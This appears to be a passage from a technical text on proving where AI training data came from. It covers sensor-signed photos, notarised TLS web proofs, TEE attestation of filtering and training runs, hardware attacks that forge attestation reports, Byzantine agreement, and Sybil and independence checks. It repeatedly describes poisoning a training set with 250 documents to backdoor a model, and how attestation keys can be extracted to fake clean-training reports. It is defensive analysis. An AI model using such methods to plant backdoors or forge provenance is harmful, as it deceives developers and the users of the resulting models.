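In September 2026, Apple announced a camera mode for the iPhone 18 Pro that signs the pixel data at the sensor (InfoQ, *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor*, 2026). *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026) quotes Apple's promise that people can verify "exactly what the camera sensor saw". Gregory, whose organisation WITNESS has asked for such features for more than a decade, welcomes the feature but still has questions.

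The distance between the sensor and the program that signs its data matters because an attacker can tamper with the data in between. Jang explains that in nearly all phones and cameras, pixels travel from the sensor to the processor over a link with no encryption or authentication. An attacker who opens the device can feed a fake video into that link with equipment that anyone can buy. The processor then handles the video as if it came from the sensor, and the signing program signs it.

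Jang's design closes this gap in four steps.

1. The sensor and the processor authenticate each other when they connect, so that the processor rejects any other hardware.
2. The sensor encrypts every frame and adds a *message authentication code*, a short tag that only a device with their shared secret key can compute. If somebody alters the frame, the tag no longer matches.
3. Each frame carries a number that never repeats, so an attacker can't record a frame and send it again.
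4. The processor checks, converts and signs the image inside a secure enclave, out of reach of the operating system.

A camera built this way would have defeated Horshack's trick, as long as the signing program refused any picture that hadn't just come from the sensor.

| Where the device signs | What an attacker who owns it can still get signed |
|---|---|
| In an ordinary app | Any file, after taking over the operating system |
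| In a secure enclave, with an unprotected link to the sensor | Video fed into the link |
| At the sensor, or in an enclave with an authenticated link | A screen or a staged scene in front of the lens |

Each row assumes that the attacker can't break the protection it names.

A signature made at the sensor breaks when the raw data is developed into a finished photograph, because developing changes the bytes. Apple develops the picture on its own cloud servers and signs the result, so the verifier has to trust Apple's cloud as well as the phone. According to InfoQ, software developers also quickly pointed out that somebody could photograph a screen.

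The same applies to any sensor. A lead meter with its own key will correctly sign a reading from bottled water that someone passes off as tap water, because the signature doesn't show where the sample came from. The verifier needs some control over what the sensor measures, for example through the unpredictable physical challenges described in a later section.

### Why a web session convinces only its user

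Much valuable data is behind a login, where a developer's crawler can't fetch it. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of how AI and blockchain technology can support each other, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) imagine a company, MedicaL Inc., that wants to train a diagnostic model on health records that patients contribute. A patient, Alice, logs in to the website of her hospital, BigHospital, downloads her record as a PDF and uploads it to MedicaL, but she could have edited the PDF or invented it.

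Alice's browser used *Transport Layer Security* (TLS), the protocol behind secure web addresses, to verify that it was talking to the hospital, but the encrypted connection alone doesn't settle whether the record came from there.

1. The hospital's server presents its certificate and proves that it has the matching private key.
2. The browser and the server agree on a secret session key $k$.
3. The server sends the record $D$ in encrypted form with a tag $\mathrm{MAC}_k(D)$, a message authentication code like the one in Jang's camera.
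4. The browser recomputes the tag. Only Alice's browser and the hospital have $k$, and the browser didn't create this message, so the hospital must have sent it.

MedicaL can't draw the conclusion in step 4 because Alice also has $k$. She can write a false record $D'$, compute $\mathrm{MAC}_k(D')$ and present both. Her forgery will look exactly like a message from the hospital. A digital signature on the record would prevent this, but TLS doesn't sign the data it carries.

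The hospital could sign its records or send them directly to MedicaL, but it would have to install new software or make an agreement with every company that asks. Three other designs work with the website as it is. They are mainly useful for data behind a login, since a developer can visit a public page without help. But they could also let a curator who crawls public pages prove to later users where each page came from.

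### Splitting the key with a notary

In the first design, Alice needs a second party, the *notary*, and doesn't have the whole session key until it is too late to cheat. The DECO protocol introduced the version the survey describes, and the Ethereum Foundation's TLSNotary software implements the same approach.

1. Alice and the notary together play the part of one browser. When they connect to the hospital, each ends up with only a share of the session key. In simplified form, $k = k_A \oplus k_N$, where $\oplus$ combines two strings bit by bit and neither share reveals anything about $k$. The hospital sees an ordinary visitor.
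2. Alice logs in and requests her record. Whenever a message requires the key, the two compute it through *secure two-party computation*, a technique that lets each use their share without showing it to the other.
3. The hospital sends the encrypted record. Alice gives the notary a commitment to it, such as its hash, and can no longer exchange it for another.
4. It is now safe for Alice to learn the whole key. She decrypts the record and shows the notary as much of it as she wants to share. With a *zero-knowledge proof*, which establishes a statement without revealing anything else, she can prove her diagnosis and keep her address private.
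5. The notary signs a statement of what Alice has proved, and MedicaL checks the signature.

MedicaL must trust the notary not to help Alice cheat, though it doesn't have to trust Alice herself. If the two combine their shares before step 3, they have the whole key and can compute a valid tag for any record Alice writes. A dishonest notary can also sign a false statement without contacting the hospital. The signature is genuine in either case, so MedicaL can't detect the fraud.

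MedicaL can rule out collusion by acting as the notary itself, but this convinces only MedicaL. If it later sells the records to another developer, the buyer has to trust MedicaL, much as it would have to trust a curator's signed statement. MedicaL could instead require Alice to repeat the session with several notaries. She would then have to corrupt all of them, assuming one company doesn't secretly run them all.

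The overhead of notarising a session seems tolerable for small records. In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) used notarised sessions to show that an AI agent's operator had not tampered with the replies it received from outside services. A notarised call typically took less than three times as long as a direct one. The overhead grows with the amount of data in the session, and Allen and colleagues consider this design better suited to simple statements, such as a person's age, than to processing large amounts of data.

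### Watching the traffic through a proxy

DECO also proposes a version that avoids the slow joint computation at the start. Alice holds the whole session key and connects to the hospital through the notary's server, which acts as a *proxy*, passing the encrypted messages along and keeping a copy. Afterwards she proves what the copied messages contain. She can't replace the hospital's reply, because the notary has already recorded it.

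The notary can still collude with Alice by recording messages that never came from the hospital. This version also depends on the network between the notary and the hospital. Alice has the key, so she can prepare a false reply with a valid tag. If she or an accomplice can divert the notary's internet traffic, they can deliver that reply as if the hospital had sent it. Network operators can divert traffic, and attackers sometimes do so by announcing false routes to other networks. Splitting the key defeats this attack because Alice can't compute the tag until she commits to a reply.

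Allen and colleagues recommend the split key when the stakes are high. Some products use both methods. For example, zkPass uses a proxy by default and switches to the split key for websites where the proxy doesn't work. A developer who buys such proofs should therefore find out which method produced each one.

### Fetching the record inside trusted hardware

Town Crier, the earliest of these designs, replaces the notary with a program in a secure enclave. Alice encrypts her hospital password so that only the enclave can read it. The program logs in, downloads the record over TLS and returns the record or the answer to a question about it. The processor adds an attestation that identifies the program. The session key never leaves the enclave, so neither Alice nor the owner of the machine can use it to forge a reply.

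MedicaL doesn't have to worry here about Alice colluding with a notary, but it must trust the processor's manufacturer and the data centre where the processor is housed. Attackers have broken such hardware, as the next section describes, but Allen and colleagues consider it the only practical option currently available for large computations on private data. MedicaL could train its model inside an enclave so that its own staff never see the patients' records.

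| Design | Who can forge a record that the hospital never sent |
|---|---|
| Split key | The notary, alone or with Alice |
| Proxy | The notary, or Alice if she can divert the notary's traffic |
| Trusted hardware | The manufacturer, or anyone who breaks the enclave |

In all three designs, an attacker can also impersonate the hospital with a fraudulent certificate and control of the network.

### When the website is wrong

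Suppose a clerk at BigHospital entered the wrong diagnosis, or an intruder changed it in the hospital's database. The server would send the false record with a correct tag, and all three designs would prove that the hospital sent it. They authenticate the server, and the server can send anything. A developer may have good reason to think that a hospital's records are usually right, but the proof is not evidence of that.

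An attacker can sometimes make a website serve poisoned data without breaking into it. Someone who buys a lapsed domain will pass every check as the website of that name. On a site where anyone can write, such as Wikipedia, the attacker can post a poisoned document and then prove that the site served it.

Users can also influence what an honest website records about them. In *πCreds*, Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a language model in an enclave reads a person's authenticated web data and issues certificates, for example that someone who has bought many espresso machines knows a lot about them. They assumed that the websites were honest and tested whether users could cheat by making purchases just to raise the model's score. A modest budget shifted the score noticeably. Alice could do something similar at no cost by describing invented symptoms to her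 doctor.

### What remains proved at each attacker level

Under the definitions used so far, the photographer with the camera is the source of a photograph, and the hospital is the source of Alice's record. Alice is a channel because the record passes through her. The trust anchors include the camera's protected key, the notary or enclave, and the certificate authorities.

| What the attacker controls | What a valid camera signature proves | What a valid web proof proves |
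|---|---|---|
| Some sources | The camera's sensor recorded the picture, though dishonest photographers may have staged theirs | The named website sent the record, though dishonest websites may have invented theirs |
| Every source | The sensor recorded the picture, but any scene may be staged | The named website sent the record, but any record may be false |
| Every source and channel | The same, but the attacker can also hold back pictures and block news of revoked certificates | The same with a split key or trusted hardware, but nothing with a proxy |
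| Every source, channel and trust anchor | Nothing | Nothing |

The camera column depends on the device being secure against its own owner, and neither the Z6 III nor the Pixel was. If the owner can break the camera's security, an attacker who controls one photographer also controls the anchor for that photographer's pictures. The damage is limited if each camera has its own key and the manufacturer can revoke it. If all cameras of one model share a key, an attacker who extracts it from one can sign as any of them.

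Web proofs are most useful when the website is honest and the attacker controls only the person who delivers the record. For example, when Alice sends records from her hospital's website, a split key or an enclave stops her from changing them, but she can still choose which ones to send.

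## Attesting the machine that collected or processed the data

When company F signs a statement that it filtered supplier D's documents with a certain program, the developer has to trust F about which program ran. The developer could check by rerunning the filter, but that doubles the work, and D may not want to hand over the originals. F can offer better evidence by running the filter in a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a protected part of a processor. The hardware then signs a statement that identifies the program. The secure enclave that fetched Alice's hospital record was one kind of TEE.

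### A locked room in the processor

Whoever administers a computer can normally read and change everything in its memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent this. The processor keeps other software out of the protected area. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, it also encrypts data before storing them in memory and decrypts them only when a computation needs them. An administrator who inspects the memory therefore sees only ciphertext.

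In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) points out that this separates the roles of running the chip, securing it and controlling the data. In the example, F or a cloud provider runs the chip, a manufacturer such as Intel secures it, and D controls the documents.

Intel's SGX protects a single program. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole *virtual machine*, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so F could move its existing filter into one without rewriting it. Nvidia's H100 graphics processor (GPU) also has a protected mode, which makes it practical to train models this way.

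### Remote attestation step by step

Suppose the developer asks F to filter D's documents and prove it.

1. **Challenge.** The developer sends F a fresh random value $n$, known as a *nonce*.
2. **Measurement.** When the protected virtual machine starts, the processor computes a hash $\mu$ of the software in it.
3. **Work.** The filter processes the documents. It then hands the processor the nonce, the hash $m_D$ of D's manifest and the hash $m_F$ of the manifest after filtering.
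4. **Signed report.** The hardware signs all of this, together with the version $v$ of its own built-in software, or *firmware*:

$$\rho = \mathrm{Sign}_K(\mu,\ v,\ n,\ m_D,\ m_F)$$

5. **Certificate chain.** The developer checks that a chain of certificates leads from the key $K$ to the manufacturer's root key, which the developer already has.
6. **Comparison.** The developer checks that $n$ is the value they sent, that $v$ is current, that $m_D$ matches D's signed statement, and that $\mu$ is the hash of the filter they expected.

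On an Intel TDX machine, the report passes through software that F controls before it is signed. The processor therefore adds a message authentication code to the report, and an enclave checks that code before signing the report. Intel certifies a key for each machine, and that key certifies the key that signs reports.

The nonce stops F from running the right filter once and sending the same report every month. But a dataset may have hundreds of later users, who can't all send a nonce before the job starts. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) suggests using a timestamp in such cases.

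The comparison of $\mu$ is easy to get wrong, because the developer has to know which program produces the expected hash. For the hardware's software, the manufacturers supply the expected values, and NVIDIA runs a service that provides them. For the filter, the developer has to build the program from source code they have examined, or trust someone who has. If the developer accepts the hash that F supplies, F can add a line of code that lets 250 chosen documents through, and the report will still match that hash.

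The report also needs the hash of any other file that affects the result, such as the shared list of trusted websites that F's filter loads.

### Binding a dataset to a training run

Chantasantitam and colleagues extended this procedure to language models, on a server with Intel TDX and an H100. Their software runs in the protected virtual machine and hashes whatever goes into an operation and whatever comes out. For a training run, the signed report contains

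$$\big(\text{train},\ c,\ H(\text{architecture}),\ H(\text{settings}),\ H(\text{tokenizer}),\ h(\text{dataset}),\ H(\text{model}),\ g\big)$$

Here $c$ is the nonce or timestamp, the tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens, and $g$ is the GPU's own attestation. Someone with the report can confirm that this model was trained on this dataset with these settings, without seeing the dataset or the model. A report on a filtering step contains the dataset's hashes from before and after filtering, so the developer can link it to the training report in the same way that the signed statements of D, F, L and M are linked.

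Most training datasets don't fit in protected memory, so they stay on a disk where the machine's owner could swap documents after an initial check. The software therefore hashes each record at the moment the record enters protected memory for training. Like Sentry's lattice hash, the combined hash must not depend on the order of the records, but this *multiset hash* multiplies where Sentry adds:

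$$h(\text{dataset}) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} f(d_i \,\|\, i) \bmod q$$

The function $f$ turns record $d_i$ and its index $i$ into a large number, and $q$ is a 2,048-bit prime. If $f$ didn't include the index, an attacker who controls the disk could return record 812 when the program requests record 40, then return record 40 later. This would change the training order without changing the product. The method requires the program to read every record exactly once.

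A curator will usually have published an ordinary hash or a Merkle root, which has a different form from this product. The software can compute both values and attest that they came from the same data. This took about five and a half minutes for 1% of BookCorpus, a collection of text from unpublished novels, and a curator needs to do it only once per dataset.

Hashing a record took roughly 2.4 milliseconds whatever the task, so the relative cost depends on how much other work each record needs.

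| Task, with the dataset on disk | Without attestation | With attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing a hundredth of BookCorpus | 236 seconds | 379 seconds |
| Training GPT-2, a small language model, on BookCorpus | 401 minutes | 425 minutes |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on about 52,000 examples | 258 minutes | 262 minutes |

When the dataset fit in protected memory, the software could hash it once with an ordinary hash, and the extra time for training GPT-2 fell to a few seconds. The comparison runs also used a TEE, so these figures exclude any slowdown from the TEE.

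Hashing the million documents from the five suppliers, at 2.4 milliseconds each, would take 40 minutes on one processor core. Hashing the 260 million documents of the 13-billion-parameter model in Souly and colleagues' experiment would take about a week, or five and a half hours on 32 cores. Hashing is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle for large models. A bigger obstacle is that the prototype used a single GPU, while developers train leading models on thousands. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave proofs for training across many machines to future work, because one corrupt machine could falsify its share.

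They also analysed the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. It proved that an attacker who controls the host computer, its disk and its network can't get a false report accepted, assuming the processor and the signing enclave work correctly. The team excludes physical attacks, such as devices attached to the memory or swapped GPUs. They also exclude *side channels*, which are indirect clues such as timing that can reveal a secret, and attacks that only stop the machine from working. By the time the paper appeared, other researchers had shown that one of the physical attacks could be done cheaply.

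### Four ways to forge or corrupt a report

TEEs on current server processors are vulnerable because the same data at the same address always encrypt to the same ciphertext. Somebody who watches the traffic between processor and memory can recognise repeated values and eventually deduce secrets. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers didn't have this weakness, but it could encrypt only 512 megabytes. Intel accepted weaker encryption to raise that limit to a terabyte, according to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026).

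WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail all use an *interposer*, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. The cost of WireTap comes from SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. The Battering RAM figures come from KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop the attack, and from Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment. The last attack in the table needs no hardware. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) describe how they carried it out on AMD's EPYC Milan processors.

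| Attack | What the attacker needed | What the attacker obtained | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, 2025 | Physical access to an Intel SGX server with DDR4 memory | The key that signs SGX reports | Under $1,000 |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Physical access to a server with DDR4 memory | The power to read and change data in SGX enclaves, and false attestation for AMD SEV-SNP machines | Under $50 |
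| TEE.fail, 2025 | Physical access to a server with newer DDR5 memory, and control of its operating system | Intel keys for forging SGX and TDX reports, and a program's signing keys from an AMD protected machine | Under $1,000 |
| EPYC Milan, 2026 | Control of the server's software, including the power to replace its firmware | The root secret behind the processor's attestation keys | None |

An attacker with an extracted Intel key can write a report about any program and any dataset and sign it on an ordinary computer, without the TEE. The WireTap team did this in less than 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Their forged reports passed the checks in Intel's verification library. The team used one to join the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on SGX to keep data private, and received the network's secret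 seed.

TEE.fail worked on machines that Intel's attestation service rated up to date, so a developer who required current firmware would not have detected the attack. Chuang and colleagues also presented another computer's GPU attestation as their own, then ran AI software without protection while passing Nvidia's attestation. The prototype of Chantasantitam and colleagues relies on the same combination of Intel TDX and Nvidia attestation. An attacker with the attestation keys could forge a report that a model was trained on a clean dataset when it was trained on a poisoned one.

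A 2020 estimate put the equipment for such an attack at about $170,000, and before TEE.fail, companies that relied on TEEs argued that only well-equipped laboratories could carry it out. Chuang and colleagues bought second-hand parts and assembled them with tweezers and a soldering iron. Intel has indicated that it can't repair the encryption of existing processors with an update, so the attack will probably remain possible as long as these servers are in use.

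### A secret that outlives every update

The Milan attack defeats a safeguard against old firmware. Suppose AMD fixes a flaw in version 7 of its firmware by releasing version 8. The owner of a server could reinstall version 7, exploit the flaw, steal the signing key and claim to run version 8. To prevent this, AMD gives each version a different key. The processor starts with a root secret $s_{255}$ and hashes it repeatedly:

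$$s_{i-1} = H(s_i)$$

Firmware version $i$ gets a key derived from $s_i$. Somebody who breaks version 7 can compute the secrets for versions 6, 5 and so on, but would have to reverse the hash function to get the one for version 8. (The real scheme has several layers, each with its own version number.)

Shen and Qin extracted the root secret, from which they can derive the key for every version, including versions AMD hasn't released yet. Each processor has its own secret, so the forged reports all carry one processor's identity. That is enough for an attacker if the developer accepts reports from any genuine AMD chip.

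AMD replied in April 2026 that it saw no need to act, because the attack depends on a flaw in Milan that was already public. That answer is weak because the versioned keys exist to keep old flaws from undermining new reports. The flaw is in code that AMD can't change after manufacture, so an attacker can always exploit it.

The demonstration covers only Milan, AMD's first processor generation with SEV-SNP. Shen and Qin found that later generations have an extra check that blocks the first step. A cautious developer can therefore reject reports from Milan processors and still accept those from newer generations.

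### What the manufacturers promise

Intel and AMD don't regard the interposer attacks as failures of their products. Intel (2025) repeated its 2021 statement that its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality and no integrity protection against an attacker with physical access. It declined to give WireTap and Battering RAM entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, but noted that some newer processors have an integrity mode that provides additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirmed that the company's position hadn't changed after the attack of that name. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

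The position makes sense for a hospital that rents a server from a large cloud provider. The hospital wants protection from hackers and from administrators who might log in remotely to snoop, and the provider uses guards and cameras to prevent physical tampering with the machines.

It makes much less sense for provenance, where the developer often wants to check on the company that owns the server. If F keeps the server in its own office, F has all the physical access it needs. WireTap advises networks that rely on TEEs not to admit just anyone's machine as a trusted member, and a developer who buys data from strangers should follow the same advice.

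This exception doesn't cover the Milan attack, which requires only control of the server's software. AMD designed SEV-SNP to withstand an owner who has that control.

### Proving who owns the machine

An ordinary attestation report shows that a processor is genuine, but not where it is or who can open the machine's case. Several schemes add this information, so that a developer can accept reports only from machines physically controlled by an organisation they trust.

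AMD certifies a *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key* (VLEK) for a particular cloud provider, whose machines sign reports with it in place of the processor's own key. AMD's design uses the processor's own key to protect the VLEK's delivery to the machine, so Shen and Qin rate the VLEK no safer than that key. An intruder who extracts the root secret from a provider's Milan server could probably get the provider's VLEK as well.

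Intel's *Platform Ownership Endorsement* is a signed statement that a machine with a particular identity number belongs to a named owner. The owner or a cloud provider signs it, rather than Intel. The developer checks that the same identity number appears in the attestation report. Three Intel engineers, Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), describe the format in a draft standard, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, and warn that an endorsement is "only as trustworthy as" its signer.

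Endorsements can also go out of date. The draft has no way to revoke a single endorsement. The issuer can revoke the certificate behind it, but that also cancels every other endorsement that depends on that certificate. Intel's tool makes endorsements valid for five years by default. Suppose a provider endorses a server in June 2026 and sells it in 2028. Unless the provider resets the machine, which gives it a new identity, the buyer's server can pass as the provider's until June 2031. Bronk and colleagues recommend such a reset, along with shorter validity periods.

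*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a scheme that any organisation can run. An administrator reads the unique identifier of each processor and signs a certificate for it. The developer checks the attestation report as usual, then confirms that its identifier matches the one in the certificate. The organisation can publish a list of revoked certificates without waiting for the manufacturer. The prototype works with the Intel and AMD systems and with a design from Arm, though Sakurai could test the Arm version only in emulation. The extra check took about five milliseconds.

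Requiring the identifiers to match stops an attacker from combining a report from a machine in his garage with a certificate for a machine in a guarded data centre. This protection holds even if the attacker has extracted the garage machine's signing key, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to the garage machine's identifier.

### When the owner is the attacker

Sakurai excludes attackers who have physical access to the organisation's own machines. For a developer, this is the most important limit of every ownership scheme. Suppose F plants poisoned documents and also owns the server used to prove that it didn't. F issues a correct certificate that the server belongs to F. Then F attaches an interposer, extracts the key and forges a report that the approved filter ran. The processor, the attestation and the ownership certificate provide no assurance beyond F's signature,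 because F can falsify all of them without help.

Independent inspection only partly solves this. Sakurai describes the Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of organisations that keeps a joint register of machines and their verified locations. Some registrations involve a visit by members. The register makes it harder to lie about where a server is, but after a visit the owner can still open the server undetected, unless a seal or another safeguard reveals it.

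The developer is better protected if F rents the server from a cloud provider that vouches for it, because F then can't physically reach the hardware. F would need an accomplice at the provider or a software attack like the one on Milan. Ordinary customers control only their own virtual machines, so F would also have to break out of its virtual machine before it could replace any firmware. The developer should add the provider to the inventory of trust anchors and check that it has no stake in the data. If all five suppliers rent from the same provider, that provider is also a common cause.

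### A genuine report about poisoned data

Suppose F runs its filter on a processor that nobody can break, rented from an honest and careful provider. D plants 250 poisoned documents among its 200,000, and the filter, which the developer has read line by line, lets them through because they don't look like spam. The developer then trains a model on the result in another TEE. The model has a backdoor, even though both reports are genuine and prove that the approved filter ran on exactly these documents and that the model came from exactly this dataset.

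Attestation proves which program ran on which bytes. But those bytes come from a source that may be dishonest, and they reach the TEE through a disk and a network that it doesn't protect. If D runs a program in a TEE to collect readings from lead meters, the report will cover whatever numbers arrive, whether they come from a meter or a laptop imitating one. A crawler in a TEE can at least prove which website sent each page, as Town Crier does, but D still chooses which addresses it visits.

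Suppliers can also discard genuine results. Some training data come from other models, and a supplier could have an attested model answer the same question fifty times, then deliver only the answer that suits him, along with its valid report. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that verifiers publish nonces that soon expire, which leaves less time for repeated attempts. They also suggest asking for a report on the whole conversation, so the verifier can see earlier questions and answers.

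Even so, attestation on sound hardware in neutral hands holds F to the filter program the developer approved, which signatures can't do. At level 3, where the attacker controls F, L and M as well as the suppliers, F still can't secretly add documents to the output or skip a rule. The attacker can still put poisoned documents into the input and try to get them past the filter. L's human labellers work outside any processor, so L can attest only to the program that recorded their labels. At level 4 the attacker has the hardware's signing keys and can produce a valid attestation report for a filter that never ran.

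## Comparing several sources

A false lead figure can carry a valid signature and a genuine attestation report. The developer needs reports on the same tap from other sources to discover that the water company wrote 4 when the water contained 18. If the company is honest but somebody alters its report on the way, the developer can detect the change by comparing copies sent over several channels.

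### How many copies outvote an attacker

Suppose the water company publishes its report on five websites that share no network, server or administrator, and the developer has no key for checking signatures. The attacker controls two of the websites and changes the figure from 18 to 4. The other three copies give 18, so a majority vote recovers the right report. With only four websites, two copies would give 18 and two would give 4. The developer would see the same four copies if the company had written 4 and the attacker had changed it to 18 on the other two websites, so no rule can give the right answer in both cases.

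In general, a message sent over $n$ separate paths, $t$ of them hostile, is sure to get through only if

$$n \geq 2t + 1$$

Dolev, Dwork, Waarts and Yung published this threshold in 1993. The developer needs an upper limit on how many paths are hostile but doesn't need to know which ones. Paths from the developer back to the company can replace some of the forward paths. According to *Perfectly Secure Message Transmission Revisited*, three forward paths and two return paths are enough when two paths are hostile, if the developer accepts a small chance of failure.

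A signature makes the task much easier. As long as the company's signing key is uncompromised, every altered copy fails the check, so the developer needs only one honest path out of a hundred to get the real report. An attacker can still replay an old report over the other paths, but the developer keeps the valid copy with the highest version number.

### A sender who gives two answers

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, studied a harder case, in which the sender may be dishonest and several recipients must all act on the same message. They imagined generals camped around a city who communicate by messenger and must all attack or all retreat, although some are traitors. Without signatures, $m$ traitors can prevent agreement unless there are at least $3m+1$ generals, so three generals can't guarantee agreement if even one is a traitor.

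The three-party case is easy to reproduce with data. The water company sends its report to two developers, P and Q. P received the figure 18, but Q tells P that it received 4. Either the company sent two different reports or Q is lying, and P can't tell which.

If the company signs its reports, Q has to show P a signed report that gives the number as 4. If Q does, P knows that the company signed two versions. Otherwise, P ignores Q's claim. Lamport and colleagues proved that with unforgeable signatures, the honest parties can agree no matter how many traitors there are, as long as the honest parties can reach each other through honest intermediaries.

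| Task | Without signatures | With signatures |
|---|---|---|
| One recipient recovers an honest sender's message when $t$ of $n$ paths are hostile | $n \geq 2t+1$ | One honest path |
| All honest parties settle on the same message when $m$ of $n$ parties are dishonest | $n \geq 3m+1$ | Any number of dishonest parties |

The parties may still agree on a false message. Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty input device can supply meaningless values, and their algorithms ensure only that every processor uses the same value. For important inputs, they recommend several separate devices, such as redundant radars in a missile defence system. For the tap, this means separate tests by the company, the health office, the university and others.

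Honest laboratories rarely report identical figures, so the most common result can be a false one. If three honest laboratories report 17, 18 and 19 and two corrupt ones both report 4, the most common result is 4 and the average is 12.4, both of which are wrong. The median is 17. As long as fewer than half of the sources are corrupt, the median of an odd number of results falls within the range of the honest ones.

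### Five sources with a shared weakness

Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of compromising each of five sources, independently of the others. The chance of compromising a majority is

$$\binom{5}{3}(0.1)^3(0.9)^2 + \binom{5}{4}(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5 \approx 0.0086$$

and the chance of compromising all five is $0.1^5 = 0.00001$. Now add a 2% chance that the attacker exploits a common cause, such as a laboratory that all five use, and so takes over all of them at once. The chance of losing all five becomes

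$$0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.00001 \approx 0.02$$

This is about 2,000 times as high as before. The next table adds the case of nine sources.

| Sources | Majority lost, no common cause | All lost, no common cause | Majority lost, 2% common cause | All lost, 2% common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0086 | 0.00001 | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| 9 | 0.0009 | 0.000000001 | 0.021 | 0.020 |

Suppose each source has a 10% chance of being compromised independently, and there is a 2% chance that a common cause compromises them all. Going from five sources to nine then lowers the risk of losing the majority only from 2.8% to 2.1%. Without the common cause, the same change would make losing the majority about ten times less likely. The developer would do better to keep five sources and halve the chance of the common cause, which lowers the risk to 1.8%. The 10% and 2% are invented, and a real developer would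 have little basis for choosing such numbers, but adding sources barely helps once the common cause is more likely than independent failures to compromise the majority.

The calculation applies to a fact that all five sources report. If the developer instead buys a different collection from each supplier and trains on all of them, one compromised supplier may be enough to plant a backdoor. Even without a common cause, the chance that the attacker compromises at least one of the five is 41%, and it rises with every supplier the developer adds.

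### When agreement is no evidence

Let $C$ mean that the attacker controls all five sources, and $A$ that all five agree. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, gives

$$\frac{\Pr[C \mid A]}{\Pr[\text{not } C \mid A]} = \frac{\Pr[C]}{\Pr[\text{not } C]} \times \frac{\Pr[A \mid C]}{\Pr[A \mid \text{not } C]}$$

An attacker who controls all five sources can make them agree every time, so $\Pr[A \mid C]$ can be 1. Honest sources sometimes disagree because of typing errors or bad instruments, so $\Pr[A \mid \text{not } C]$ is at most 1. The last fraction is therefore at least 1, and agreement can't make total control less likely.

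In the example with the common cause, assume that honest sources always give the true figure and compromised ones always give the same false one. All five then agree only if they are all honest, which has a probability of $0.98 \times 0.9^5 \approx 0.579$, or all compromised, which has a probability of 0.020. Once the developer has seen them agree, the probability of total control is

$$\frac{0.020}{0.020 + 0.579} \approx 0.033$$

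When the sources agree, the probability that the attacker controls all of them rises from 2.0% to 3.3%, because agreement rules out every case in which the attacker controls only some. The comparison is still useful, since a figure from a single source would have had an 11.8% chance of being false. If there were no common cause that could compromise every source at once, agreement would have reduced the chance of a false figure from 10% to about 0.002%.

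The attacker can also fake the small differences that real measurements show, with figures such as 3.9, 4.0 and 4.2, so a developer who distrusts perfect agreement could still be fooled. The developer needs evidence from outside the five sources, such as the small trusted sample described in a later section.

### One person with many names

An attacker may be able to pose as five suppliers even if it can't compromise five real ones. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) gives that name to an attack in which one party presents several identities to defeat a system that relies on redundancy. A developer who knows the suppliers only through messages has three ways to find out whether they are different parties: testing them directly, asking other suppliers or relying on a trusted authority.

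To test directly whether the suppliers are separate parties, the developer has to ask them to do something that one party couldn't do alone. For example, the developer could ask them all to solve separate computational puzzles within the same minute, or to store large amounts of unique data. Douceur proved that an attacker with $\rho$ times the resources of the weakest honest supplier can still pass as $\rho$ suppliers. If the developer tests the suppliers' computing power one after another, the attacker can use the same computer each time and pass as any number of them.

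References from other suppliers are even easier to abuse. Suppose the developer accepts any newcomer for whom two existing suppliers vouch. The attacker sets up two plausible companies, gets both accepted, and has them vouch for fifty more. Douceur showed that, in general, if $q$ references are enough for acceptance, $q$ dishonest parties can introduce an unlimited number of false identities.

The remaining option is an authority that gives each party exactly one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur doesn't explain how the authority should ensure this, and that in practice somebody has to check manually or in person. A developer can check five suppliers this way, but not the owners of a million websites.

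Douceur also warns that many systems implicitly depend on an authority. A system that identifies computers by their internet addresses relies on ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names and addresses. A developer who counts domain names as separate sources similarly relies on domain registrars, which will sell one customer a thousand names.

### Testing whether sources are independent

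Honest sources can also depend on one another. If four newspapers take their figure for lead in the water from the water company's press release, the developer has five documents but only one measurement. Four comparisons can reveal hidden connections between sources.

| What the developer compares | What a match may reveal | How an attacker can avoid a match |
|---|---|---|
| Owners, directors and bank accounts | One person behind several suppliers | Register the companies under other people's names |
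| Hosting firms, networks and administrators | A shared channel | Rent from several firms |
| Signing keys, login providers and certificate authorities | A shared trust anchor | Open separate accounts with different providers |
| Errors in the data | Copying, or a shared instrument | Rewrite each copy |

Shared errors are stronger evidence of a common origin than shared facts, because independent sources can agree simply by being correct. Two reports that spell a street name correctly may well have separate origins. Suppose that both contain the same misspelling, that any writer misspells the name 1% of the time, and that there are fifty equally likely misspellings. Two independent writers would make the same mistake with a probability of $0.01 \times 0.01 / 50$, or one in 500,000. If one report copied the other, the probability is one in 100, so the shared misspelling is 5,000 times as likely.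 It doesn't prove dishonesty, since both writers may have used the same faulty map.

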